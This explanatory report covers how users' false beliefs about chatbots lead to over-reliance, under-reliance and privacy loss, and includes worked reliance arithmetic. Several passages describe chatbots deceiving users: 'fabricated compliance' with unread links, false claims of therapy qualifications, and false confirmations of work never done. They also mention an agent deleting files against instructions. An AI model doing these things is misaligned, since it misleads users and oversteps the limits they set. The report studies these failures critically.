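# How mistaken beliefs about language models lead to misuse, over-reliance, under-reliance and deception

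## What a mental model of a language model is, and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini on these models, and people use them to find information, write letters and computer code, or talk about their troubles. A user's mental model of a chatbot is their set of beliefs about what it can do, what it remembers, where its answers come from and who else can read the conversation. Some of these beliefs are often wrong. Researchers have linked the errors to several harms, in which people give chatbots tasks they cannot do, believe false answers, turn down useful help, reveal private information, or mistake the program for a person. It is less clear how much of the harm the errors cause. In at least one experiment, people who understood a system better made more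 mistakes with it.

### Mental models

Psychologists call a working picture of this kind a mental model. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world and use it to try out actions before taking them. Someone designing a bridge represents the steel and the load in words or numbers, reasons from these to a result, and uses it to predict whether a train can cross. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations in the way a tide does. But Craik warned that every such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has a property the real thing lacks or lacks one the real thing has. Some error is therefore normal, and it matters when it affects something the person is using the model to predict or decide.

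Forty years later Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators. He found that their mental models of the calculators were incomplete, unstable and without clear boundaries, so they mixed up similar devices. They pressed CLEAR repeatedly, even on machines that did not need it, and some knew that the extra presses were unnecessary. Following one rule that worked on every calculator meant they didn't have to remember how the machines differed. An odd action therefore need not come from a false belief. Norman also distinguished the system itself, *t*, from the user's mental model of it, *M(t)*, and the researcher's account of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. A study of what people believe about chatbots produces only *C(M(t))*, so it can misdescribe users' beliefs, which can themselves be wrong about the chatbot.

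Mental models also differ in depth. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a functional model, which is knowing how to use a system, from a structural model, which also includes how and why it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer keeps typed text only after someone presses "save". The novice can predict that switching the computer off too early will lose the work, which is enough for daily use but doesn't help when the computer fails to start.

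Structural knowledge made people better users in the 2012 study, but not in a more recent one. In the first, Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people a music recommender for five days. Everyone had 15 minutes of instruction in using it, and half had another 15 on how it chose songs. The participants whose mental models improved most were the most likely to get the program to play what they wanted. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant and planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had only learned to operate it, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A listener who knows how a recommender weighs "mellow" against "energetic"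 can tell which control to move, but knowing how a program generates sentences does little to help anyone spot a bad one.

A user's mental model of a chatbot can be wrong because the user believes the chatbot has a capability it lacks, or because they haven't noticed one of its critical properties. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) counts both as misconceptions, and adds that the same belief can be right about one product and wrong about another. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python code in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. Whether a user was mistaken to expect this ability depended on the product, the date and the subscription.

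### How a chat product works

Many errors come from confusing the model with the product around it. Lin (2026) distinguishes the two in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Developers train the model and then freeze it, and a company adds instructions, storage, filters and tools around it.

A language model is trained on a very large body of text, split into tokens that are each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ₋₁, the model returns a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), which means raising the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. The trained model contains a lossy compression of the text, not the documents themselves, so it is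 a mistake to believe that it looks up its answers in a database. Models do sometimes reproduce famous or boilerplate passages word for word, which gives this belief some basis, but Lin describes most output as a recombination of patterns from many sources. A user who pictures a database will naturally mistake an invented reference for a retrieved one. Such inventions are fabrications, false content that a model presents as fact, which many people call hallucinations.

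Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which answers are better. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people commonly believe it adds a removable filter over a neutral core. Some products do also have separate filters. The official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, combines censorship in the weights with filters on the company's servers. Another consequence of this training probably matters more to ordinary users. People tend to prefer answers that sound convincing, and research that O'Brien and colleagues cite found that training on human judgements can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

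A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so correcting a chatbot does not change the model. A user may still believe that it has learned the correction for good. This belief may carry over from other software. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter in a guidebook for designers, notes that streaming services adjust their recommendations to what people watch, which leads people to expect the same of other products. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), one interviewee wondered whether the company relabelled past chats and used them to train the model. That does not happen during a chat, though a company may well keep conversations and train a later model on them.

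To write an answer, the software repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens; at low temperatures, it nearly always picks the most likely one. The same question can therefore produce different answers, so a user is mistaken to treat the first as the only answer the model "has". Asking again can show that an answer is unreliable, but agreement between several answers doesn't prove that any of them is right.

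The model can take into account only the text in its context window at one time: the company's standing instructions, the conversation, and any documents the product has added. A user may mistakenly believe that everything said earlier in a long conversation is still in the window. Once a passage drops out, it doesn't affect the next answer unless the product puts it back.

Many products have a separate memory store that saves details from past conversations and inserts the ones that seem relevant into later ones. A substantial group of the 18 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that memory lasted only for a single chat. Users who believe this may start a new chat to clear earlier details, but that may not work when the memory store is switched on. In *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), most of the 20 users were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT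 had stored about them.

Tools let a product search the web, run code or send mail. The model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window for the next step. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent. Users can wrongly assume that a product has a tool it lacks, for example when they paste a link into a chatbot with no web access and expect it to read the page. They can also underrate a product by judging it on what the model can do without tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, a 2024 system that connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools.

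Finally, the company may keep logs that the user never sees. A chatbot that remembers nothing can still leave a record, though users can easily believe otherwise. WildChat, the collection that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, holds more than a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot had no user accounts and no memory from one session to the next, but its users had to agree to share their transcripts and IP addresses, and the conversations are now openly available to researchers. Products differ in what the company keeps, for how long and for whom. Lin therefore objects to guidance from the American Psychological Association that treats whatever authors enter into generative AI as probably accessible to the organisation running it. The objection is fair as a description of the technology, but the Association's assumption is still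 safer for a user who has not read a product's terms.

### Misuse, reliance and deception

The vocabulary for these problems comes from research on automation that predates chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways pilots, plant operators and others deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

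*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes a case of misuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse often starts with false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one per cent of the other hours. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and may well stop listening.

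Writing on AI safety generally uses "misuse" to mean deliberately using a model to do harm, such as writing malware or running a fraud. This report calls that *malicious use*. Here, *misuse* means using a model in good faith for a task it is unfit for, or in a way that doesn't suit it. This is somewhat wider than Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because a person can misuse a chatbot without believing any of its output, for example by spending an hour trying to get a picture from one that produces only text.

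*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output or action when it is wrong, or without the checking that the stakes warrant. A traveller who takes a visa rule from a chatbot and books a flight without checking the consulate's website is over-relying, even if the rule is correct. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a model's help, or never seeking it, when it would have improved the result. Someone who works through a foreign-language letter with a dictionary because they believe chatbots cannot translate is under-relying if a chatbot would have done better. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

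*Deception* means causing a false belief in a user, intentionally or not, so a reply can be deceptive whether or not language models can intend anything. For example, when a chatbot without web access responds to a pasted link with a confident summary of the page, the user believes it read the page. O'Brien and colleagues call such replies "fabricated compliance". *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits, such as empathy, intentions or a stable identity, to a system. A person who tells a chatbot a friend's secret because it seems discreet is anthropomorphising it, and any harm would come through the chat logs.

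### From a false belief to a harm

A mistaken belief does damage when it leads to an action and that action leads to harm. For example, a student might ask a chatbot about an article, get a made-up summary, and lose marks for citing it. A mistaken belief caused this harm only if the student thought the chatbot had read the article and skipped reading it for that reason. If the student was short of time and would have risked using the summary anyway, correcting the belief would not have prevented the harm.

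We should expect gaps between what people believe about a system and how they use it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching the automation on also affect behaviour, so an operator may trust a system and not use it. The reverse also happens. Beginning programmers in a study that O'Brien and colleagues cite assumed that generated code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs.

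No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from a mistaken belief to a decision to harm. Researchers can use theory to work out the conditions under which a wrong estimate of a model's ability would lead to a worse decision, but not how often people meet those conditions. Surveys and interviews measure beliefs most directly, but they rely on self-report and seldom include observations of what people then do. Experiments are the best test of cause, because researchers can change what some participants believe and compare how they act with how the others do. However, the harm in a laboratory is usually a wrong answer on a practice task. Chat logs record what people typed, but researchers have to infer the belief behind it. For example, a user who pastes a link into a chatbot that cannot open it may be mistaken, or may just be seeing what happens. Incident reports trace a real harm back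 to its causes, but they don't show how many people held the same belief without any harm resulting, and their information about the belief often comes from someone with a reason to claim ignorance.

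## Taxonomies that link mistaken beliefs to harm

About a year before ChatGPT appeared, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The paper sorts 21 risks into six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, and illustrates them with invented exchanges between a user and a chatbot. It labels each risk "observed" if it was already well documented, or "anticipated" if more work was needed to find out how likely it was and in what circumstances it would matter.

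Users' beliefs about the system matter most in the area of human-computer interaction harms, which covers people "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like". Its three entries are over-reliance and unsafe use, exploiting users' trust to obtain private information, and harmful stereotypes.

### Chatbots that seem human

In this account, over-reliance starts with a chatbot's fluent replies. People are used to talking only with other people, so a user may infer that the chatbot has other human traits too, such as empathy, sound reasoning or a stable identity, and then trust it with things it cannot do. Weidinger and colleagues, who labelled this risk "anticipated", invent an example in which an anxious, sad user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot says it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. They add that people who see a chatbot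 as an agent may blame it for its mistakes and overlook the company that built it.

The example combines two errors. One user might accept the offer because the chatbot seems to care. Another might accept it because they believe the chatbot's claim to have a qualification, which is a false statement about a product. Telling people that chatbots have no feelings would help only the first user.

The evidence for this mechanism was thin in 2021. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Kim and Sundar, in which people gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots, even though they knew the chatbots weren't human. Many studies have appeared since. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 ethics studies of human-like chatbots published from 2021 to 2025, and found that most dealt with risks and few connected measured effects on users to advice for designers.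 The review also cites Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses to chatbots, a measure that includes trust. Because extra trust helps people when the chatbot is right and harms them when it is wrong, this result doesn't settle whether human-like design is harmful on balance. Some ethicists in the review think such design can support users' well-being and include people whom other services leave out.

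Weidinger and colleagues also label the entry on private information "anticipated". A user might ask what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot might reply that it depends on their mood and ask how they are feeling. Companies could use what people reveal in such conversations for surveillance or to make a product more addictive. Weidinger and colleagues describe several reasons why users might reveal private information. Some trust a human-like chatbot as they would trust a person, and in a 2019 study by Ischen and colleagues, people did disclose more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Others talk freely because they know that no human is listening, and so don't fear judgement. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, said that "when you remove the human, you remove the stigma entirely". A chatbot could also steer the conversation towards revealing topics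 without the user noticing.

People may disclose too much to a chatbot because they take it for something like a person, or because they correctly see that it is a machine. A notice telling users that they are dealing with a machine might make the second group more open. Both groups need to know who keeps the conversation and who can read it.

The entry on stereotypes is the only one of the three labelled "observed". In its example, Jack asks an assistant called "Jannine" to book a table for dinner, and she replies that his wish is her command. The female name and submissive reply suggest that assisting is naturally a woman's job. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of five South Korean voice assistants, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Most voice assistants did not use language models at the time, so this evidence comes from an older technology.

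The harm comes from what the product suggests about women, so it can occur even if Jack knows that Jannine is software. In 2021, this was the only documented harm in this area, and it had the least to do with misunderstanding a chatbot. The claim that misunderstanding leads to over-reliance or loss of privacy was still a prediction. Cases have since reached the courts, including lawyers' filings with fabricated citations.

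### Whether a more accurate model can do more harm

Weidinger and colleagues put false information in a separate area, misinformation harms, though these harms also involve a user who believes the false answer. In one of their examples, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness and double vision, which are symptoms of an aneurysm, and the chatbot says that it is probably a hangover. The answer does damage only if the user accepts it and stays at home.

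They therefore suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to come to depend on it, so its failures have more serious consequences. They present this as arguable and give no figures for how much people would use or check either model.

Some arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Suppose that a person has *N* questions, puts a share *u* of them to a model, and checks a share *c* of its answers. The model is right with probability *a*, a check always catches an error, and an error that slips through costs *s* on average. The expected harm is

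*H* = *N* · *u* · (1 − *a*) · (1 − *c*) · *s*

The 50% model gets 50 times as many answers wrong as the 99% model. The better model therefore does more harm only if heavier use, less checking and higher stakes together multiply the harm by more than 50. For it to do more harm with equal use and stakes, people would have to check more than 98% of the weaker model's answers, even if they checked none of the better model's. The table gives invented cases for a person with 1,000 questions.

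| Model and user | Questions asked | Wrong answers | Share checked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accurate, wary user | 100 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 50% accurate, less wary user | 300 | 150 | 80% | 30 |
| 99% accurate, trusting user | 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 99.9% accurate, trusting user | 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The argument holds when the trusting user of the 99% model, who misses 10 errors, is compared with the wary user, who misses 5. It fails when the comparison is with the less wary user, who misses 30, unless each error the trusting user misses does more than three times as much harm. That could happen if people ask the weak model for film recommendations and the strong one about their medicines.

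The danger is greatest while trust grows faster than accuracy. The last line of the table shows that reliance has a limit. Once someone puts every question to the model and checks none of its answers, their reliance cannot increase, and further accuracy can only reduce the number of errors. A better model can then do more harm only if people trust it with more serious matters.

The wary user may answer the other 900 questions from memory or a quick web search. If they get 5% of these wrong, they make 45 more mistakes, for a total of 50, while the trusting user makes 10. The 99% model therefore causes more errors than the 50% model (10 versus 5) but leaves its user better informed. The wary user would make fewer mistakes overall only if their other sources were wrong less than about once in 180 questions. Weidinger and colleagues compare the hazards of the two models, which don't include these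 45 mistakes.

### Errors that dismiss the model

Weidinger and colleagues do not list under-reliance among their 21 risks because someone who under-relies on a language model misses a benefit, and their taxonomy leaves benefits out. They say that weighing the benefits would take a separate analysis. The closest risk they list is unequal access to the benefits, which covers people who lack the hardware, software or skills to use a model. It does not cover someone who has a chatbot open but wrongly decides that it can't help.

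Lin describes six misconceptions that he calls folk theories, informal explanations that people use to understand a technology and decide how to act towards it. Both experts and lay people hold them. Three are dismissive: that language models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, and that they merely repeat what they memorised in training. Two others each cover a pair of opposite errors: that a chatbot remembers everything about its user or nothing, and that models reason and feel as humans do or understand nothing at all. The sixth, that safety training is a removable filter added by developers, is neither dismissive nor humanising.

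Each of these starts from something true. Developers train models to predict the next token, but it is a mistake to treat that as a full account of what a finished product can do. Lin's counterexamples are products with access to outside information. PaperQA2, which finds and reads scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on a test of questions about the research literature. Human experts with doctoral-level training scored 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. A researcher who thinks of such a system as autocomplete and searches by hand may well get a worse answer.

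The "average of the internet" theory has some basis in experience, because chatbots often write blandly. Lin cites research in which stories written with a model's help were individually more creative but more similar to one another. He attributes the blandness mainly to product choices, such as low temperature settings, cautious standing instructions and training that rewards generic phrasing. People who think the blandness is inevitable have no reason to try a different prompt.

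People who believe that language models work by memorising text may reject original output as copied. They may also look only for copied passages, which Lin considers a weakness of publishers' rules on AI, because a model can copy the structure of someone's argument without repeating any of its sentences. An author who runs a draft through a plagiarism checker could miss this kind of copying.

Lin objects that risk taxonomies classify harms by type and severity without diagnosing the folk theories behind them. This objection applies to most of the DeepMind list, but less to its entry on anthropomorphism, which names the false inferences. In his own scheme, Lin mostly traces the mistakes of researchers who test models, designers who build products and institutions that write rules, and he seldom shows a belief leading to an injury or a loss. He also does not measure how many people hold each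 belief.

Some of Lin's examples are also debatable. The publisher SAGE warns authors that the training data of "some LLMs" might stop at a certain year, leaving their knowledge incomplete. Lin classes this as confusing the model with the product, since many products can search the web. But the warning is true of a chatbot without search, and an author who follows it will check for recent work, which is sensible whether or not the chatbot can search.

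### A table of beliefs, actions and harms

The DeepMind taxonomy covers harms better, while Lin's is better on beliefs. The table below combines them by linking each mistaken belief to an action and the resulting harm. It also includes mistaken beliefs about what a model knows about itself and about whether it will follow instructions, which neither taxonomy treats as separate errors. The cases are hypothetical.

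| Subject | Mistaken belief | Action | Possible harm | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where answers come from | The chatbot looks up its answers in stored documents | A charity worker copies a statistic and its source into a grant application | The source does not exist, and the charity loses the grant | Over-reliance |
| Competence | Good answers on one subject show that it is reliable on others | A patient follows its advice on a dose | The patient takes too much | Over-reliance |
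| Competence | It is only autocomplete | A tenant does not ask it to explain a lease | The tenant misses a costly clause that it would have pointed out | Under-reliance |
| Knowledge of itself | It knows what it has read and whether it is right | A manager asks if it read the whole report, and accepts its "yes" | The summary leaves out pages that never reached the model | Over-reliance, deception |
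| Memory | It remembers everything the user has told it | A user with a nut allergy, mentioned months ago, asks for a recipe | The recipe contains nuts | Over-reliance |
| Memory and privacy | It forgets everything when the chat ends | An employee pastes in a client's file | The company keeps a copy, which later leaks | Loss of privacy |
| Obedience to instructions | It will always do as it is told | A user tells an agent to delete nothing, and leaves it running | The agent deletes files that have no backup | Over-reliance |
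| Having a mind | It cares about the user and will keep them safe | Someone in a crisis confides in it and tells nobody else | Help comes too late | Misuse, over-reliance |

The belief about self-knowledge can make it harder to correct the others. A careful user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot whether it is sure. The chatbot produces its reply by predicting text, just as it produced the answer, and may confirm a mistake or describe work it never did. Some replies are accurate. For instance, if a product lists a web search tool in the context window, the model can correctly report that it can search the web. But the user can't tell from the reply alone whether it is accurate.

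People can easily misjudge how reliably a model follows instructions, for a similar reason. An instruction such as "delete nothing" is text in the model's context window. Training makes the model likely to follow it, but it does not block deletion the way a read-only folder setting does. During a long task, the instruction may drop out of the window. An agent that reads e-mail or web pages also takes in text written by other people, which may contain other instructions.

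Lin holds that current models have no consciousness and no unified beliefs or intentions. Philosophers dispute the claim about consciousness, but the last row of the table does not depend on who is right, because a chatbot that felt concern might still be unable to call an ambulance.

Several of these beliefs have an opposite that is also harmful, and correcting one can push a user into the other. Someone who hears that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may stop trusting it on drug doses, but may also stop asking it about leases. In the memory rows, a user who learns that the chatbot forgets old conversations will mention an allergy again, but may then feel safe pasting in a client's file.

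A single row in a taxonomy is also better suited to harms that can come from one reply, such as a recipe that endangers a user with a nut allergy. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm from caring, companionable chatbots builds up over a relationship, and that no individual reply has to be faulty.

### Frequency and cause

The table doesn't show how often any of this happens, and neither does the label "observed" in the DeepMind taxonomy. The taxonomy applies that label, for example, to material harm from false information, and its example is a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 that agreed that a patient should kill themselves. Medical practitioners were testing the chatbot with a fictitious patient, so they observed a dangerous answer but no resulting harm.

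*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combined existing lists of risks into one scheme with seven domains, and by 2026 it drew 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The number of frameworks that mention a risk measures only what their authors worry about. One of the repository's 24 categories is "overreliance and unsafe use". Its broad definition covers anthropomorphism, emotional dependence, weakened social ties, the exploitation of trust by malicious actors, and reliance on AI in critical situations such as medical emergencies. None of the categories is about under-reliance. The closest is on systems that people can't interpret, and its definition mentions mistrust.

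*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses expert opinion to estimate the size of these harms. It reports a Delphi study that asked 272 specialists about the 24 categories in three rounds, from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the spread of the group's answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. Experts rated severity only for categories in which they claimed expertise, and 111 of them claimed it for over-reliance. For each category they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told them to rate the most severe.

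Over-reliance ranks 20th of the 24 risks by severity in a scenario where governments and companies take no new measures. It ranks 8th in a separate question, where all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The experts also rated health care "highly vulnerable" to over-reliance, with a median rating of 4 out of 5.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may differ because certain risks are prominent among non-specialists, or because the severity scale misses some concerns. The scale's design supports the second explanation. Its ten columns include physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covers emotional dependence or weakened social ties, though both are in the definition of the category. The scale is also weighted towards large disasters. A lawyer's brief with fabricated citations could easily cost $10,000, one panellist pointed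 out, and that loss is on the scale's border between negligible and minor.

The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies take affordable precautions. A catastrophic outcome means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That estimate is hard to accept as it stands for over-reliance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Such different risks may all have received at least 5% partly because panellists were reluctant to give the most severe category a probability of zero. The rankings are probably more informative than the percentages, though they are also opinions.

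The panellists' comments are more useful for understanding how the harm might come about. One restated the 99% argument from experience, saying that because generative AI is nearly always accurate, people "lose their sense of suspicion over time" and then miss its big errors. Another expected most of the damage to come from unsafe use of AI systems by "people who don't understand their limitations". A third blamed the firms that deploy AI, saying they have reasons to ignore even effective ways of reducing over-reliance. If the third panellist is right, teaching users about AI's limitations would leave much of the problem unsolved.

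A taxonomy can't show which of these explanations is correct, because a case fits a row if it includes the listed belief, action and harm, regardless of how they are connected. For example, someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis may believe that it cares about them but have turned to it only because the waiting list for a therapist was six months long.

Measuring the effect of the belief takes four numbers. Let *b* be the share of users who hold the mistaken belief, *p*₁ the chance that such a user takes the risky action, *p*₀ the chance that the same user would take it without the belief, and *h* the chance that the action ends in harm. The harm per user that the belief causes is then

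*b* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) · *h*

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 users think a chatbot cares about them, and that 10% of these users rely on it in a crisis, compared with 8% if they did not hold the belief. If one in a hundred of those crises ends badly, four of the believers are harmed. All four cases would seem to confirm the last row of the table, but correcting the belief would have prevented fewer than one of them on average, because about 3.2 would be expected without it.

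The user in the DeepMind example thinks the chatbot is a qualified therapist because it told them so. Weidinger and colleagues trace this group of risks partly to how developers train models and design products, and the Delphi panel held developers far more responsible than users for most risks. A company could prevent that false belief by stopping its chatbot from claiming qualifications, without teaching anyone how a language model works.

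## A formal account of over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether a mistaken belief about a chatbot changes what someone does depends on how serious an error would be, how long a check takes and what the person would do without the chatbot. Most researchers who have described these choices mathematically start by sorting a user's decisions into four cells.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
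|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

### Measuring reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) presents this scheme as a diagram. The scheme leaves out what the user would have answered alone. For example, someone who already thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and hears the same from a chatbot, would have been wrong without the chatbot.

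Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the model's and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. It lets researchers pick out the cases where either the user or the model was right at first, but not both. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on these cases:

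- *Relative AI reliance* is how often users switch to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right. A low figure means under-reliance.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often users keep their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. A low figure means over-reliance.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two cruder measures that don't depend on whether the user or the model was right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the model's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the model's answer.

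Suppose that someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's help.

| First answers | Questions | What the user does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| User wrong, model right | 30 | Switches 24 times | 24 |
| User right, model wrong | 10 | Switches 6 times | 4 |

The agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 75%. Relative AI reliance is 80% (24 of 30), but relative self-reliance is only 40% (4 of 10). In the four-cell table, 16 cases would count as over-reliance, though in 10 of them the user had made the same mistake unaided.

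The evidence conflicts on whether this user relies on the model too much or too little. They got 78 answers right but would have got 80 by always accepting the model's, which suggests too little reliance. But their low self-reliance suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can lead to such contradictions. They define reliance as how often a person takes the model's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would take it. A person can do worse than this ideal by following the model too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

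The user in the example followed the model in 30 of 40 disagreements, and the model was right in exactly 30. If the questions held enough clues to tell good answers from bad, the user relied on the model the right amount but sometimes in the wrong cases, and so got 12 answers wrong. If they held no clues, the best policy was to switch to the model's answer every time, which would have got 30 right instead of 28, so the user under-relied.

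Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it in the wrong cases reduced their performance much more. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal decision-maker's performance with hindsight, which overstates it, but a more conservative method led to the same conclusions. Telling these participants that the AI was less accurate than they thought would have helped little, because they needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

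All these measures suit questions with one right answer. But a chatbot may argue for both options, give a reply that is only half right, or influence a user gradually over a long conversation. For such uses, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing a user's draft with the final text, or asking whether the user achieved their goal. By the second standard, people under-rely if they don't use the model and miss a result they would have got only with it. To judge this, researchers would have to know what would have happened if those people had used the model, which is hard to establish outside an experiment.

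### When checking pays

Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *k* the cost of a check, and *w* the cost of doing the task by hand. For simplicity, assume that a check finds every error, that the user then redoes the task by hand, and that work by hand is always right. The expected costs are

- accept without checking: *qL*
- check: *k* + *qw*
- do it by hand: *w*

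Checking is better than accepting when *q*(*L* − *w*) > *k*, so it is worthwhile when errors are common or harmful and checks take little effort. But people don't know *q*, so they act on what they believe it to be.

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a chatbot to pull the payment terms out of contracts. Doing this by hand takes 20 minutes per contract, checking the chatbot's answer takes 6 minutes, and sorting out a mistake that slips through takes 120 minutes. The chatbot is right 90% of the time. The table shows how many minutes per contract the bookkeeper would expect each option to take under three different beliefs about the chatbot, followed by how many minutes the resulting choice would really take.

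| Believed accuracy | Accept | Check | By hand | Choice | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.4 | 6.4 | 20 | Accept | 12 |
| 90% (correct) | 12 | 8 | 20 | Check | 8 |
| 20% | 96 | 22 | 20 | By hand | 20 |

The bookkeeper who believes the model is 98% accurate over-relies on it and loses 4 minutes per contract. The bookkeeper who believes it is 20% accurate, perhaps after trying a much older model, under-relies on it and loses 12 minutes per contract.

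Many wrong beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy don't change what the user does here. Anyone who puts the accuracy between 30% and 94% will check the answers, as a correctly informed person would. That includes someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong half the time. But someone who overestimates the accuracy by only 5 points will stop checking. In a survey that asked both people how accurate the chatbot was, the person who checks would give the less accurate estimate.

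Over-reliance also doesn't require a mistaken belief. If a check took 15 minutes instead of 6, a bookkeeper who knew the true accuracy would accept every answer, because accepting would take up 12 minutes on average and checking would take up 17. One contract in ten would still be wrong, and each of these would count as over-reliance in the four-cell table. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that much over-reliance is a strategic choice like this. In one of their experiments, 114 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and over-reliance fell as the reward for accuracy rose. This supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward, at least in a game where an error costs only a small bonus.

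The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that a mistake loses the bookkeeper only 40 of the 120 minutes, and the firm loses the rest. With the 6-minute check, the bookkeeper loses 4 minutes on average by accepting and 8 by checking, so they accept, although checking would save time for the two combined. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a more general model, where workers choose how often to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking. Workers in the model do everything by hand, delegate everything unchecked, or delegate everything and check. Small differences in how well they can spot errors can move them abruptly between these choices.

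A more accurate AI can then make the results worse. Take a bookkeeper who knows exactly how accurate the chatbot is but cannot spot any of its errors, and who again loses 40 minutes to each mistake. If the chatbot is right 40% of the time, the bookkeeper loses 24 minutes on average by accepting its answers, so they work by hand, which takes 20 minutes, and the contracts are correct. Once the chatbot is right 60% of the time, they lose only 16 minutes on average by accepting, so they switch. The total time per contract, including the firm's share, then rises from 20 minutes to 48.

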